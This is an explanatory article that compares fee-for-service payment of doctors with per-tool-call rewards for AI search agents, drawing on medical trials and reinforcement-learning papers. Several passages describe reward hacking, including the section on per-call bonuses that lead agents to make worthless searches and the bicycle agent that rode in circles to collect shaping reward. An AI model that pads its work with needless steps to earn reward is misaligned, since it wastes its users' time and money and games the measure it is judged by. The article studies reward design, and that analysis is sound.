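# Rewarding AI agents for actions rather than outcomes, and what fee-for-service medicine shows about unnecessary steps

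## What does it mean to reward actions rather than outcomes?

An agent is a person or program that acts on someone else's behalf. Under action-based reward, an agent earns reward for taking a certain kind of step, whatever the step achieves. Outcome-based reward depends only on the final result, such as a recovered patient or a correct answer. Health insurers have long had to choose between the two when they pay doctors, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same choice when they train software agents.

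When a doctor in the United States scans the knee of a patient with traditional Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, the doctor bills under a fee schedule. That schedule covered about 9,000 types of service in 2024, including imaging and tests, according to *Physician and other health professional services* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Each service has its own code, according to KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians*, and the clinician claims payment for each one separately. The doctor earns the fee whether or not the scan changes the treatment.

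A search agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that answers hard questions by querying a search engine and reading the results. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, trained one with a small bonus for each use of a tool. A fully correct answer earned 0.9. Each tool call added 0.5% of whatever the answer had earned, up to 30 calls, so the bonus for a fully correct answer could reach at most 0.135. A wrong answer earned no bonus, whereas a doctor's fee doesn't depend on the result. The developers added this condition because an unconditional bonus might have encouraged redundant searches.

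### How a reward becomes a behaviour

A language model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, steps in which it uses an outside program. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* that agents need tools to retrieve information, compute, and act on outside systems. In the search agent from *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a tool's name and its search terms between an opening and a closing marker. Software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues writing. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. The number of rounds is largely open. The training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), for instance, permits any number of searches.

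Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, shapes how the model uses that freedom. The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next step, given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final answer. The reward is a number that the developers' formula assigns to the rollout. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as maximizing J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a rollout, R(τ) is its reward, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. J(θ) is therefore the average reward of the rollouts that the policy produces.

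In training, the model attempts the same question several times (16 times in *LexiHorizon*), with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The formula scores each attempt. An optimiser then adjusts θ slightly to make the steps in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The process repeats with the next question. After enough rounds, the model habitually does whatever tended to accompany high scores.

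A doctor can read the fee schedule and decide to ignore it, but a model in training need not know the reward formula, because the reward only sets the direction and size of an adjustment to the model. A bonus for searching can therefore produce more searching even if the model has nothing like greed. Shen and colleagues point out that a single score for the whole rollout credits every action in it equally. If an attempt contains one decisive search and six unnecessary ones and ends in the right answer, the update tends to make all seven more likely.

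### Ways to pay a doctor, and their AI counterparts

Birch (2015), in *Paying for prevention in clinical practice*, a paper on how to pay dentists, points out that any payment method can provide any level of income, and that the choice of method changes what clinicians have to do to earn it. The table sets five payment methods beside the reward designs that most resemble them.

| Payment method | What the payer pays for | What one more test brings the provider | Nearest reward design for an AI agent |
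|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each service delivered | Another fee | A bonus for each tool call |
| Salary | Time worked | Nothing | No bonus for tool calls |
| Capitation | Each patient on the list, per period | Nothing, and the provider bears its cost | A fixed budget for a run of tasks |
| Bundled payment | All the care in one episode, such as a hip replacement and the recovery from it | Nothing, and the provider bears its cost | A fixed budget for one task |
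| Payment by outcomes | The patient's health, or its improvement | Nothing, unless it improves the result | A reward for a correct answer |

Birch notes that fee-for-service has no natural ceiling, since spending can rise as long as clinicians can deliver more services. Designers of AI rewards usually build one in, such as the 30-call limit in *LexiHorizon*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists another, a retry reward under which each repeated search earns a fraction of what the previous one earned.

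Of the ways to pay doctors, salary is the loosest match to a reward in AI training. A salaried doctor keeps treating patients out of duty or to keep the job, but a model learns nothing from a reward that is identical for every rollout, because no attempt scores better than any other. So AI training that gives no bonus for tool calls always rewards something else, normally the answer.

England's National Health Service used a form of bundled payment confusingly called "Payment by Results", in which the results were patients treated. The Department of Health's *A simple guide to Payment by Results* (2010) explains that hospitals received a national price for each stay from admission to discharge, for example £5,640 for a hip operation. The price depended mainly on the type and complexity of the treatment. A hospital that met the required standard for less money kept the difference, so an extra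 test during the stay generally reduced its surplus. An extra admission brought in another payment, because the government deliberately paid for volume to shorten waiting times. A bundle removes the reward for extra steps within the unit the payer has chosen, but still rewards extra units.

Under a bundled payment, a provider keeps whatever it doesn't spend, but AI budgets often include no reward for using less. Yan and colleagues, for example, let their agent make at most nine calls per question, a cap that gives no credit for stopping at two. *LightSearcher* (2025) comes closer to a bundled payment. It records the fewest calls used in any successful attempt at a question and reduces the reward for later attempts that use more.

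Payment by outcomes is rare in medicine. Birch gives the example of the physician to the royal court of Siam around 1900, who received a fixed fee for every day that the royal family was well. A much larger trial began in July 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched a ten-year programme called ACCESS for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Sutton and Shiff (2025), in *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments*, say its payment "rewards health outcomes rather than required activities". Under the rules in CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation receives a fixed sum per patient for 12 months of care, and CMS withholds half of it until the year is over. In the programme's first year, an organisation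 earns the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets, such as a 10-point fall in systolic blood pressure. If only 40% do, it earns 80% of the full amount, and the outcome adjustment can never take away more than half.

So even ACCESS is a mixture, and a fairly gentle one compared with a typical reward for an AI agent, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The fixed sum also excludes laboratory tests and imaging, which unaffiliated companies still bill for under fee-for-service. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the programme will expand to cover chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and tobacco cessation.

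### Why anyone pays for actions

One reason to reward actions, even when the result is what matters, is that the result can come late. CMS has to wait a year to learn whether a patient met the targets. Prevention is even harder to judge by results, because a dentist cannot observe when a tooth would have decayed without treatment. Results can also come late for AI agents, and sometimes they never come. Nong and colleagues found that when they limited each attempt to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), only 67% of attempts produced a valid answer, while nearly all did with 128,000. An attempt that reaches the limit before answering provides almost no evidence of whether its searches were any good.

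Outcomes are also noisy, since medical care is only one of many causes of health. Birch warns that if a whole profession were paid by outcomes, clinicians would have reason to prefer the patients most likely to improve, and payers would have to correct for each patient's risk. The AI version of this problem is that one final score gives good and bad steps equal credit. *VideoSearcher* (2026), which describes an agent that researches questions about videos, states that rewarding every tool call can lead to over-searching, while rewarding only the final answer gives weak guidance on which tools to use.

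Outcomes are also harder to grade than actions. Rudmik, Wranik and Rudisill-Michaelsen (2014), in *Physician payment methods*, observe that pay-for-performance schemes for doctors are likely to end up measuring processes because suitable outcomes are hard to define. Open-ended research questions pose a similar problem. Nong and colleagues needed a second language model to mark each answer on a five-level scale, whereas a script can count tool calls.

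The best reason to reward actions, at least for AI, may be that an untrained agent might never try the tool. Training can only reinforce steps that occur in some rollout, so a reward for correct answers can't reinforce searching if the model answers every question from memory. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training in two stages. In the first, which used 350 questions, a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, regardless of its answer. The second, which used 8,148 questions, dropped the search reward and rewarded overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. The first stage is a very pure form of action-based reward, but a second search earned nothing extra, and that reward ended once the model had learned to search. *DeepDiver* (2025) is more selective, giving a bonus for a correct answer that used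 search, but only on questions where every attempt without search failed.

Health services sometimes use fees for the same purpose. Birch describes a Scottish trial in which dentists on capitation received an extra fee for sealing children's molars. The proportion of children aged 12 to 14 with sealants was 7.1% higher among those dentists' patients, though the unadjusted difference was not statistically significant.

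### Unnecessary steps and underuse

A step is unnecessary if its marginal value, the improvement it is expected to add to the steps before it, is worth less than the money and time it takes and the problems it causes later. The first search for an obscure person may be indispensable and a fifth, in nearly the same words, worthless, but a bonus per call rewards both equally. Yan and colleagues put live web search at only $0.50 per thousand calls, but each call also takes time, and Nong and colleagues warn that old search results pile up in the model's working text and interfere with later queries.

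The word "expected" matters as well. A sensible query can return nothing because the page with the answer spells a name differently, and a scan for a suspected fracture can show an intact bone. Neither step helped, but both were reasonable given what the agent knew at the time, so neither was unnecessary in this sense. Counting every step that turned out not to matter therefore overstates the number of unnecessary ones. Conversely, ordering a scan for no good reason is still a poor decision on average, even if the scan happens to reveal something treatable.

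A high number of steps is weak evidence for similar reasons. When doctors do more under fee-for-service, Rudmik and colleagues class the additional care as productivity if it is appropriate and as what economists call supplier-induced demand if it is not. They add that the two are hard to tell apart, and that how much of each occurs is an empirical question.

Underuse, the opposite error, means leaving out steps that would have been worth taking. Birch describes an extreme form under capitation, "supervised neglect", in which a dentist accepts patients and collects the fixed payment but does not give them appropriate care. Patients have some protection if they can move to another dentist, because the payment moves with them. Model training lacks this protection, so the reward formula alone has to discourage underuse.

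Penalising an agent for using tools can discourage useful steps as well as unnecessary ones. Yan and colleagues trained two versions of their agent with the same rewards for answers and formatting, except that one version lost part of its answer reward whenever it used a tool. On a set of questions about recent news, the version without the penalty used a tool every time and got 32.3% right, while the penalised version used one on 88.4% of questions and got 29.1% right. The penalised version was less accurate on all five test sets, by 2.4 to 10.3 percentage points, which suggests that many of the searches it skipped would have been useful.

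## Does paying clinicians per service increase low-value care?

Paying clinicians per service probably increases low-value care, but nobody knows by how much. Most researchers have counted services, and they have usually found that doctors deliver more when they are paid for each one. Far fewer have measured low-value care (tests and treatments that bring patients little or no benefit for their cost and risk), because that requires a standard for what each patient needed.

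Many doctors also choose how they are paid. If doctors who like to intervene prefer to be paid per service, doctors paid that way will provide more services even if the payment method changes nobody's behaviour. Random assignment rules this out, so this section starts with the experiments, although there are few.

### Experiments with doctors and students

Hickson, Altemeier and Perrin (1987), in *Physician Reimbursement by Salary or Fee-for-Service*, randomly assigned trainee doctors in a children's clinic to a salary or to a fee for each visit. Over nine months, patients of the doctors on fees averaged 2.70 visits, compared with 2.21 for patients of the salaried doctors. Nearly all of the difference came from visits by healthy children (1.42 compared with 0.99). Cochrane's 2021 review, *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*, treats these extra visits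 as a possible sign of unnecessary care. That reading is reasonable but not the only one, because paediatric guidelines recommend regular check-ups. The doctors on fees missed fewer of the recommended visits, but they also scheduled some beyond the guidelines.

*Prepayment with office-based physicians in publicly funded programs* describes a second randomised trial, in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The trial assigned children's doctors either to visit fees at twice the normal Medicaid rate or to capitation with a share of the financial risk. It also compared both groups with the regular programme, which paid low fees, and found that capitation had no adverse effect on primary care visits. Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen (2011) report in *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* that visits were more frequent under the high fees than under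 capitation. The size of the fee may therefore matter as much as whether there is one.

Neither trial could establish exactly how much care each child should have had. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the right amount themselves in a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn. Forty-two medical students acted as doctors, each treating 15 imaginary patients and choosing between 0 and 10 services for each. The best number was three for patients in good health, five for those in intermediate health and seven for those in poor health. A screen showed the student's profit and the patient's benefit for every possible choice, so nobody had to overtreat out of ignorance. Both were real money, and the experimenters gave the benefit to a charity that treats cataract patients.

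The researchers randomly assigned 20 of the students to fee-for-service payment and 22 to capitation. Under both methods, providing *q* services cost the student *q*²/10 units of the experiment's currency. A student on capitation received 12 units per patient, for a profit of 12 − *q*²/10, which was highest when the student provided no services. A student on fee-for-service was paid more with each additional service, and for four of the five illnesses profit was highest at the maximum of ten services.

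If the students had cared only about patients, the average would have been five services. It was 6.60 under fees and 4.40 under capitation. The averages for each type of patient are more revealing:

| Patient's health | Best number of services | Average under fees | Average under capitation | Benefit lost under fees | Benefit lost under capitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3 | 5.96 | 3.11 | 15% | 7% |
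| Intermediate | 5 | 6.68 | 4.55 | 9% | 15% |
| Poor | 7 | 7.16 | 5.54 | 6% | 17% |

Under fee-for-service, the healthiest patients got about twice the care they needed, while the sickest got almost exactly the right amount. Capitation served the healthiest patients well but gave the sickest too little care. The difference in lost benefit between the two methods was statistically significant only for patients in good health. Across all patients, the loss was about 10% under fee-for-service and 13% under capitation, so on this evidence neither method is plainly worse for patients in general, and which one does more harm depends on how sick the patients are.

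For the fifth illness, the experimenters had set the fees so that profit peaked at five services. Every student paid per service gave exactly five to the patient who needed five, and the patient who needed seven got too few on average. So these students overtreated only when an additional service increased their profit.

Profit was far from the students' only motive. Only 8% of their choices earned the maximum profit, and no student chose it every time. But only two of the 20 students on fees and four of the 22 on capitation always provided the number of services that was best for the patient. The stakes were tiny, since one unit was worth five euro cents, and a student on capitation who provided five services rather than none gave up about 12 cents. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues accept that their results support only qualitative conclusions, which seems right. The direction of the effect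 is believable, but the 33% gap between the two groups doesn't show how large the difference would be in a hospital.

Payment methods seem to influence practising doctors as well as medical students. Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Using artefactual field and lab experiments*, gave practising physicians, medical students and other students the same kind of task, and found that all three groups responded consistently to the incentives. Reif, Hafner and Seebauer (2020), in *Physician Behavior under Prospective Payment Schemes*, added a participant who played the insurer and bore the cost of treatment. The doctors in their experiment behaved much like the students who faced the same medical scenario. Participants also took the insurer's losses into account, which could lead them to provide too little care. Whether doctors put patients first more than students do is unsettled,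 and Reif and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors gave patients less benefit than students did.

Cochrane reviewers found 27 studies of payment in outpatient care, 12 of them randomised, in a search that ran to March 2019. They had moderate confidence that higher fees increase child immunisation, by about 25%. This was their firmest finding about fees, and it slightly complicates the case against fee-for-service because vaccination is worthwhile care. They had low confidence that adding fees to another form of payment increases the quantity of services, by about 37% (95% confidence interval 7% to 76%). They also had low confidence that fees lead to more unnecessary services than salary does, since the evidence came only from the trial with the healthy children. They could reach no conclusion about patients' health.

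### What happened when the fees changed

Governments sometimes change fees for reasons unrelated to patients, which gives researchers something close to an experiment on a much larger scale. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb, 2014) uses one such change in Medicare. Medicare calculates a doctor's fee by multiplying three numbers: a national dollar amount, the number of units the service is worth, and an adjustment for local costs. In 1997, officials merged the 210 areas used for the local adjustment into 89. Wisconsin, for example, went from eight areas to one. Fees fell in many urban counties and rose in many rural ones. Where fees rose, the average increase was 1.8%.

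Clemens and Gottlieb compared the affected counties with similar ones in states that kept their boundaries, using the claims of 5% of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005. Before the reform, care had grown no faster in the places that stood to gain, but afterwards it did. In the long run, a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care, though the response took several years to build. US budget officials had assumed the opposite, that doctors would make up for a fee cut by providing more care.

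The additional care was mostly elective, such as cataract removal and colonoscopy. Dialysis and cancer procedures hardly responded to higher fees. Doctors who weren't radiologists also supplied more magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans where fees had risen, which suggests that higher fees led some of them to buy scanners. Most of the growth came from more intensive services. The number of services changed little, so counting them would have missed it.

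Elective care can be valuable. A cataract operation, for example, can restore someone's sight. To assess the value of the additional care, Clemens and Gottlieb looked at patients with cardiovascular disease, who also received more care where fees rose. They found no significant effect on deaths, hospital stays or heart attacks. This is consistent with the additional care being of low value, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a real benefit.

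The Medicare reform changed the size of fees but not the method of payment. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues summarise two cases in which the method itself changed. When Danish general practitioners moved from a lump sum to capitation plus some fees, they provided more diagnostic and curative services and referred fewer patients to specialists. Quebec instead replaced pure fees with a base wage and smaller fees, and its doctors provided fewer services but spent longer on each. Both results are consistent with the incentives, but they don't show which services were unnecessary, and in Quebec the drop in volume may even have improved the remaining care.

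The best natural experiment on low-value care concerns hormone injections for prostate cancer. American urologists bought the drugs at a large discount and Medicare reimbursed them at a much higher price, so each injection was very profitable. MDedge reports that Medicare then cut its payment for a monthly dose from $356 in 2003 to $311 in 2004 and $176 in 2005.

Shahinian, Kuo and Gilbert (2010), in *Reimbursement policy and androgen-deprivation therapy for prostate cancer*, followed 54,925 men diagnosed in those three years. They classed the injections as inappropriate when they were the main treatment for a localised tumour of low or moderate grade, because they were unlikely to extend these men's lives, and as appropriate when given alongside radiation for a locally advanced tumour, because trials had established that the combination extends life. Inappropriate use fell from 38.7% of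 the relevant patients in 2003 to 30.6% in 2004 and 25.7% in 2005, while appropriate use did not fall. Among men with localised but high-grade tumours, who fell between the two groups, use declined in 2005, after the larger cut, but not in 2004.

So the lower price cut inappropriate treatment by about a third and apparently did not reduce the treatment that patients needed. One of the researchers, quoted by Nordqvist in Medical News Today, said that money matters most where the benefit is in a "gray zone". The elective care in the Medicare study fits this explanation.

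Five years later, two of the same researchers cast some doubt on this explanation. Shahinian and Kuo (2015), in *Reimbursement cuts and changes in urologist use of androgen deprivation therapy*, reasoned that urologists at academic hospitals had less to lose from the cut because they are more often on a salary. If profit explained the injections, the gap in use between academic and other urologists should have narrowed. They studied 27,169 men with lower-risk tumours who had neither surgery nor radiation. Between 2002 and 2007, inappropriate use fell from 49.0% to 33.6% among patients of non-academic urologists and from 44.7% to 28.9% among patients of academic ones. The odds of treatment (the chance of receiving it divided by the chance of not receiving it) were about 30% higher with a non-academic urologist both before and after the cut.

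Use was also falling where no such profit existed, including in Ontario and in US veterans' hospitals. Shahinian and Kuo suggest that doctors were reacting to prominent studies from 2005 onwards that linked the drugs to fractures, diabetes and heart disease. The deepest payment cut also came in 2005, so the timing can't separate the two explanations.

Their test also has a weakness, because academic affiliation is only a rough stand-in for salary. Two-thirds of the urologists in the sample counted as academic, and many of these academic urologists may also have profited from the injections. Most likely, the payment cut and the side effects both contributed, as Shahinian and Kuo conclude, which would make one third an overestimate of the effect of the cut alone.

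### Doctors who own the scanner

Some doctors self-refer, meaning they send patients for scans on equipment in which they have a financial interest, often a machine in their own office. Other doctors send patients to independent radiologists and earn nothing from the scan. If the two groups are otherwise alike, comparing them shows how the fee affects the decision to order a scan.

Hillman and colleagues (1990) examined 65,517 episodes of care by 6,419 physicians for four common conditions, including low back pain and coughs and colds. Self-referring doctors, who used their own imaging machines, obtained images 4.0 to 4.5 times as often as doctors who used radiologists. Owning a machine may lead doctors to order more imaging, but doctors who already order many X-rays also have the most reason to buy a machine. Hillman and colleagues could not determine which group used imaging more appropriately,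 so the doctors without machines might in principle have been ordering too little.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, dealt with part of this problem in *Higher Use of Advanced Imaging Services by Providers Who Self-Refer* (2012) by following the same doctors over time. It identified doctors who began to self-refer in 2009, by buying or leasing a scanner or joining a practice that had one. These doctors ordered an average of 25.1 MRI scans for Medicare patients in 2008 and 42.0 in 2010, an increase of 67%. Over the same period, orders fell by 7% among doctors who never self-referred and by 3% among those who self-referred throughout.

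Before the switch, the new owners ordered only slightly more scans than the doctors without scanners (25.1 against 20.6), which suggests that they had not always been heavy users. Some may still have bought a scanner because they expected to need it more. GAO estimated that self-referral led to 400,000 additional MRI and CT (computed tomography) scans in 2010, costing Medicare about $109 million, but it did not establish how many were unnecessary.

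Some radiologists have tried to measure that by counting negative scans, which show nothing wrong. HealthExec's *Self-referral and negative spinal MRI findings go hand-in-hand* describes a review of 500 consecutive lower-back MRI scans at one radiology practice, ordered by two groups of doctors. Negative results were 86% more frequent in the group with a financial interest in the scanner. Among patients whose scans showed a problem, the number of lesions was about the same in both groups, which suggests that these patients were similarly sick. Diagnostic Imaging's *Self-Referred Knee MRIs Done More Often Than Needed* covers a similar comparison of 700 knee scans.

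If one group of doctors gets many more negative scans than another from similar patients, it is probably scanning people with a lower chance of disease, so its average scan is worth less, though a single negative scan doesn't prove that ordering it was a mistake. The back study's weak point is that its two groups of patients differed in age. Those in the financial-interest group were seven years younger on average (49.8 against 56.9), and younger spines tend to have less wrong with them, so age probably explains some of the 86%.

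### Low-value care by payment method

Two large studies measured low-value care directly and compared payment methods, although neither could assign doctors at random. In Ontario, Bouck, Ferguson and colleagues (2018), in *Physician Characteristics Associated With Ordering 4 Low-Value Screening Tests in Primary Care*, studied 2,394 family doctors. They chose four tests that Canadian guidelines advise against in particular circumstances:

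- a repeat bone-density scan within two years
- an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for a patient at low risk of heart disease
- a chest X-ray for a patient at low risk of heart and lung disease
- a Pap test, which screens for cervical cancer, for a woman under 21 or over 69

The researchers divided the number of tests each doctor ordered by the number of times the doctor could have ordered one, so that having more patients didn't by itself make a doctor look worse. They then identified the doctors in the top fifth for at least two of the tests. Doctors in a practice model based mainly on fees had about twice the odds of being in this group as doctors in a capitated model (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 2.94).

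This is fairly good evidence that paying per service is associated with low-value care in particular. It is less clear that the fee for the test was responsible, since a family doctor who orders a bone scan doesn't necessarily earn anything from it. Fees may work more indirectly, for instance by rewarding short visits in which ordering a test is quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one.

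The largest comparison comes from the US military, which treats service members, retirees and their families in its own hospitals, where surgeons are salaried, and also pays civilian hospitals to treat them under fee-for-service. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) analysed 304,908 operations on the shoulder, knee, wrist and ankle between 2016 and 2023, using definitions of low value from earlier research. For example, trimming torn knee cartilage counted as low-value if the patient was over 40 and had no other procedure on the joint at the same time. By these definitions, 20% of operations were low-value in the salaried hospitals and 35% in the civilian ones.

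The raw gap overstates the difference between payment methods. The definitions of low-value surgery depend on age, so a hospital with many young soldiers will have fewer low-value operations however it pays its surgeons. Schoenfeld and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.41 after adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses, region and military rank, while the raw percentages give about 2.2. If the rate under salary is 20%, an odds ratio of 1.41 puts the rate under fees at roughly 26%, which is still substantially higher but well below the raw 35%.

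The pattern also varied a great deal by operation. Schoenfeld and colleagues repeated the analysis without active-duty personnel, whose reasons for surgery may be different:

| Operation | Low-value under salary | Low-value under fees | Adjusted odds ratio, fees against salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotator cuff repair (shoulder tendons) | 19% | 33% | 2.03 |
| Acromioplasty (shaving bone in the shoulder) | 16% | 24% | 1.70 |
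| Wrist arthroscopy (keyhole surgery) | 28% | 29% | 0.73 (not significant) |
| Ankle arthroscopy | 26% | 21% | 0.60 |
| Partial meniscectomy (trimming knee cartilage) | 60% | 61% | 0.55 |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, knee and ankle surgery was significantly less likely to be low-value under fee-for-service. Although these were only two of the five operations, the exception is serious because the knee operation accounted for 58% of all the low-value surgery in the study. Schoenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for this result and call for further research.

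All of these percentages are also shares of the operations that surgeons performed, so they don't measure how many patients avoided surgery. If surgeons paid per service operate on more patients of every kind, the number of low-value operations could rise while their share stayed the same. The study could therefore understate the effect of fees as well as overstate it.

### Causes other than the fee

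A fifth of the operations by salaried surgeons were low-value, even though they earned no fee for operating. Schoenfeld and colleagues list several other reasons. Surgeons may disagree about when an operation is justified, or the evidence may be thin. A department may want to maintain its volume of procedures so that its surgeons stay practised and keep their operating theatre slots. Some surgeons also believe that an operation with poor results elsewhere works better when they perform it.

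Habit seems to matter too. In Ontario, each year since medical school raised a doctor's odds of being a frequent user of low-value tests by about 3%. Compounded over 24 years, that is as large as the difference between being paid by fee and by capitation. Individual doctors varied even more. The median doctor ordered an electrocardiogram after about 5% of check-ups on low-risk patients, some never did, and at least one did after 94%. The 18% of doctors whom Bouck and colleagues classed as frequent users ordered 39% of the low-value tests. Payment methods alone can't explain this spread, since thousands of doctors in the province shared the same few payment models.

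Fear of lawsuits is another common explanation. For many years, active-duty patients in the US military could not sue over negligent treatment in a military hospital, although their relatives could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to test the explanation and found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This legal difference may account for some of the overall gap between the military's salaried hospitals and civilian ones, but it cannot explain the results in the table above, which exclude active-duty patients.

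Patients also want treatment, particularly when insurance pays for it. Shahinian and Kuo suggest that a man newly diagnosed with cancer may find it hard to accept doing nothing, and that academic urologists may have more time to discuss the risks. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, a large American study that began in the 1970s, people used less care of every type when they had to pay part of the bill. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues note that this hardly harmed the average person's health but did harm the health of poor people who were already sick.

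In some settings these other influences seem to outweigh the payment method. In a study of health-plan members published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Conrad, Maynard and colleagues found no significant relation between how primary care doctors were paid and how much care their patients used or what it cost. The patients' age and sex and the generosity of their insurance mattered much more. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues cite similar results, including a comparison in Ontario that found no difference in hospital use between fees and capitation, and a Norwegian study that found a rather small payment effect. However, all of these studies measured total use. A payment method could leave the total unchanged and still shift care from patients who need it to patients who don't, as happened to some extent in the Bonn laboratory.

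Low-value care can also fall while the payment method stays the same. From 2016–2019 to 2020–2023, the odds that an operation was low-value fell by 22% in military hospitals, where clinicians earn salaries, and by 7% in civilian hospitals, where they earn a fee per service. Schoenfeld and colleagues credit a central reorganisation of the military hospitals and more than a decade of effort to reduce such care.

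## Why does a reward per action produce unnecessary steps?

Paying an agent for each step changes the point at which it is worth stopping. Suppose the agent can either finish a task now or first take one more step, such as a search or a scan. Let Δp be the change that the step makes, on average, to the chance of success. The agent earns *w* for success and a bonus of *b* for taking the step, and it bears a cost of *c*. The step increases the agent's expected reward when

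*w*·Δp + *b* > *c*

The designer of the reward, such as a health insurer or an AI developer, values success at *V* and has to consider the step's true cost, *k*. So the designer wants the step only when

*V*·Δp > *k*

A step that meets the agent's condition but not the designer's is unnecessary. The two conditions select the same steps when *b* = *c* − *w*·*k*/*V*. If an agent bears the full cost of each step and gains as much from success as the designer does, the right bonus is zero. If it gains as much but bears none of the cost, the right bonus is a charge of *k* per step. A positive bonus is right only when the agent bears more than the full cost or gains less from success than the designer does.

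### Seven searches instead of three

Suppose a search agent has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly from memory, and each search changes that chance by the amount in the table. A correct answer is worth 1 to both the agent and the designer. Each search uses resources worth 0.02, but this doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

| Search | Change in chance of success | Chance of success afterwards | Agent's gain without a bonus | Agent's gain with a bonus of 0.05 | Designer's gain |
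|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 6 | −0.01 | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −0.03 | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | 0.74 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The agent should stop after three searches, because a fourth adds 0.01 of value and costs 0.02. If it is rewarded only for the answer, it gains from the fourth search anyway and is indifferent about a fifth. A bonus of 0.05 per search makes seven searches worthwhile for the agent, even though the last three add nothing or do harm. Its chance of success is then 80% after seven searches, instead of 83% after three.

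Making the bonus depend on a correct answer, as *LexiHorizon* does, helps only if the bonus is small. If each call adds 5% to the reward for a correct answer, and a wrong answer earns nothing, the expected reward in this example still peaks at seven searches, though narrowly. *LexiHorizon* used 0.5%, which puts the peak at five, so the agent would make one worthless search but no harmful ones.

For a doctor, *b* is the fee and *c* is the doctor's own cost of providing the service, so the doctor gains the margin between them. A doctor who has bought a scanner has already paid most of the cost of the next scan, which may help to explain why new owners ordered so many more scans. The formula also implies that the margin matters most for services of little benefit, since a doctor would provide a service with a large Δp anyway. That fits what happened with hormone injections for prostate cancer,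 where inappropriate use fell after Medicare cut the price but appropriate use did not.

Developers can create a positive *b* without writing a bonus for tool calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward for covering the steps in a reference solution. More calls raise the chance of matching one of those steps, so this reward encourages excess calls unless there is a penalty for them.

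A penalty for actions can also be too large. Some developers multiply the reward for a correct answer by 1 − λ if the agent searched at all. *TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that searching then raises the expected reward only when *p*₁ − *p*₀ > λ·*p*₁, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with search. If λ is 0.1 and a single search would raise the chance from 85% to 90%, the agent gets a higher expected reward by not searching, because the gain of 0.05 is less than 0.09. If the resources used by that search are worth only 0.02 in reward, the designer would have wanted the agent to search.

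The formula applies to one step at a time, which works when each step adds less than the one before. Sometimes a step, such as a search that finds only the correct spelling of a name, is useless alone but makes the next one valuable. We then have to compare whole sequences of steps.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping, and it caused problems long before language models. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 account by Randløv and Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

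Klassen illustrates the problem with an agent that moves along a short row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and an agent that repeats this often enough collects more than it would by finishing.

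Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let *s* be the current state of the task and *s′* the state after the next step. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, and let γ be the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The additional reward for the step has to take the form

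*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γ·Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

This addition does not change which policies are best, but any other addition can, unless one assumes more about the task.

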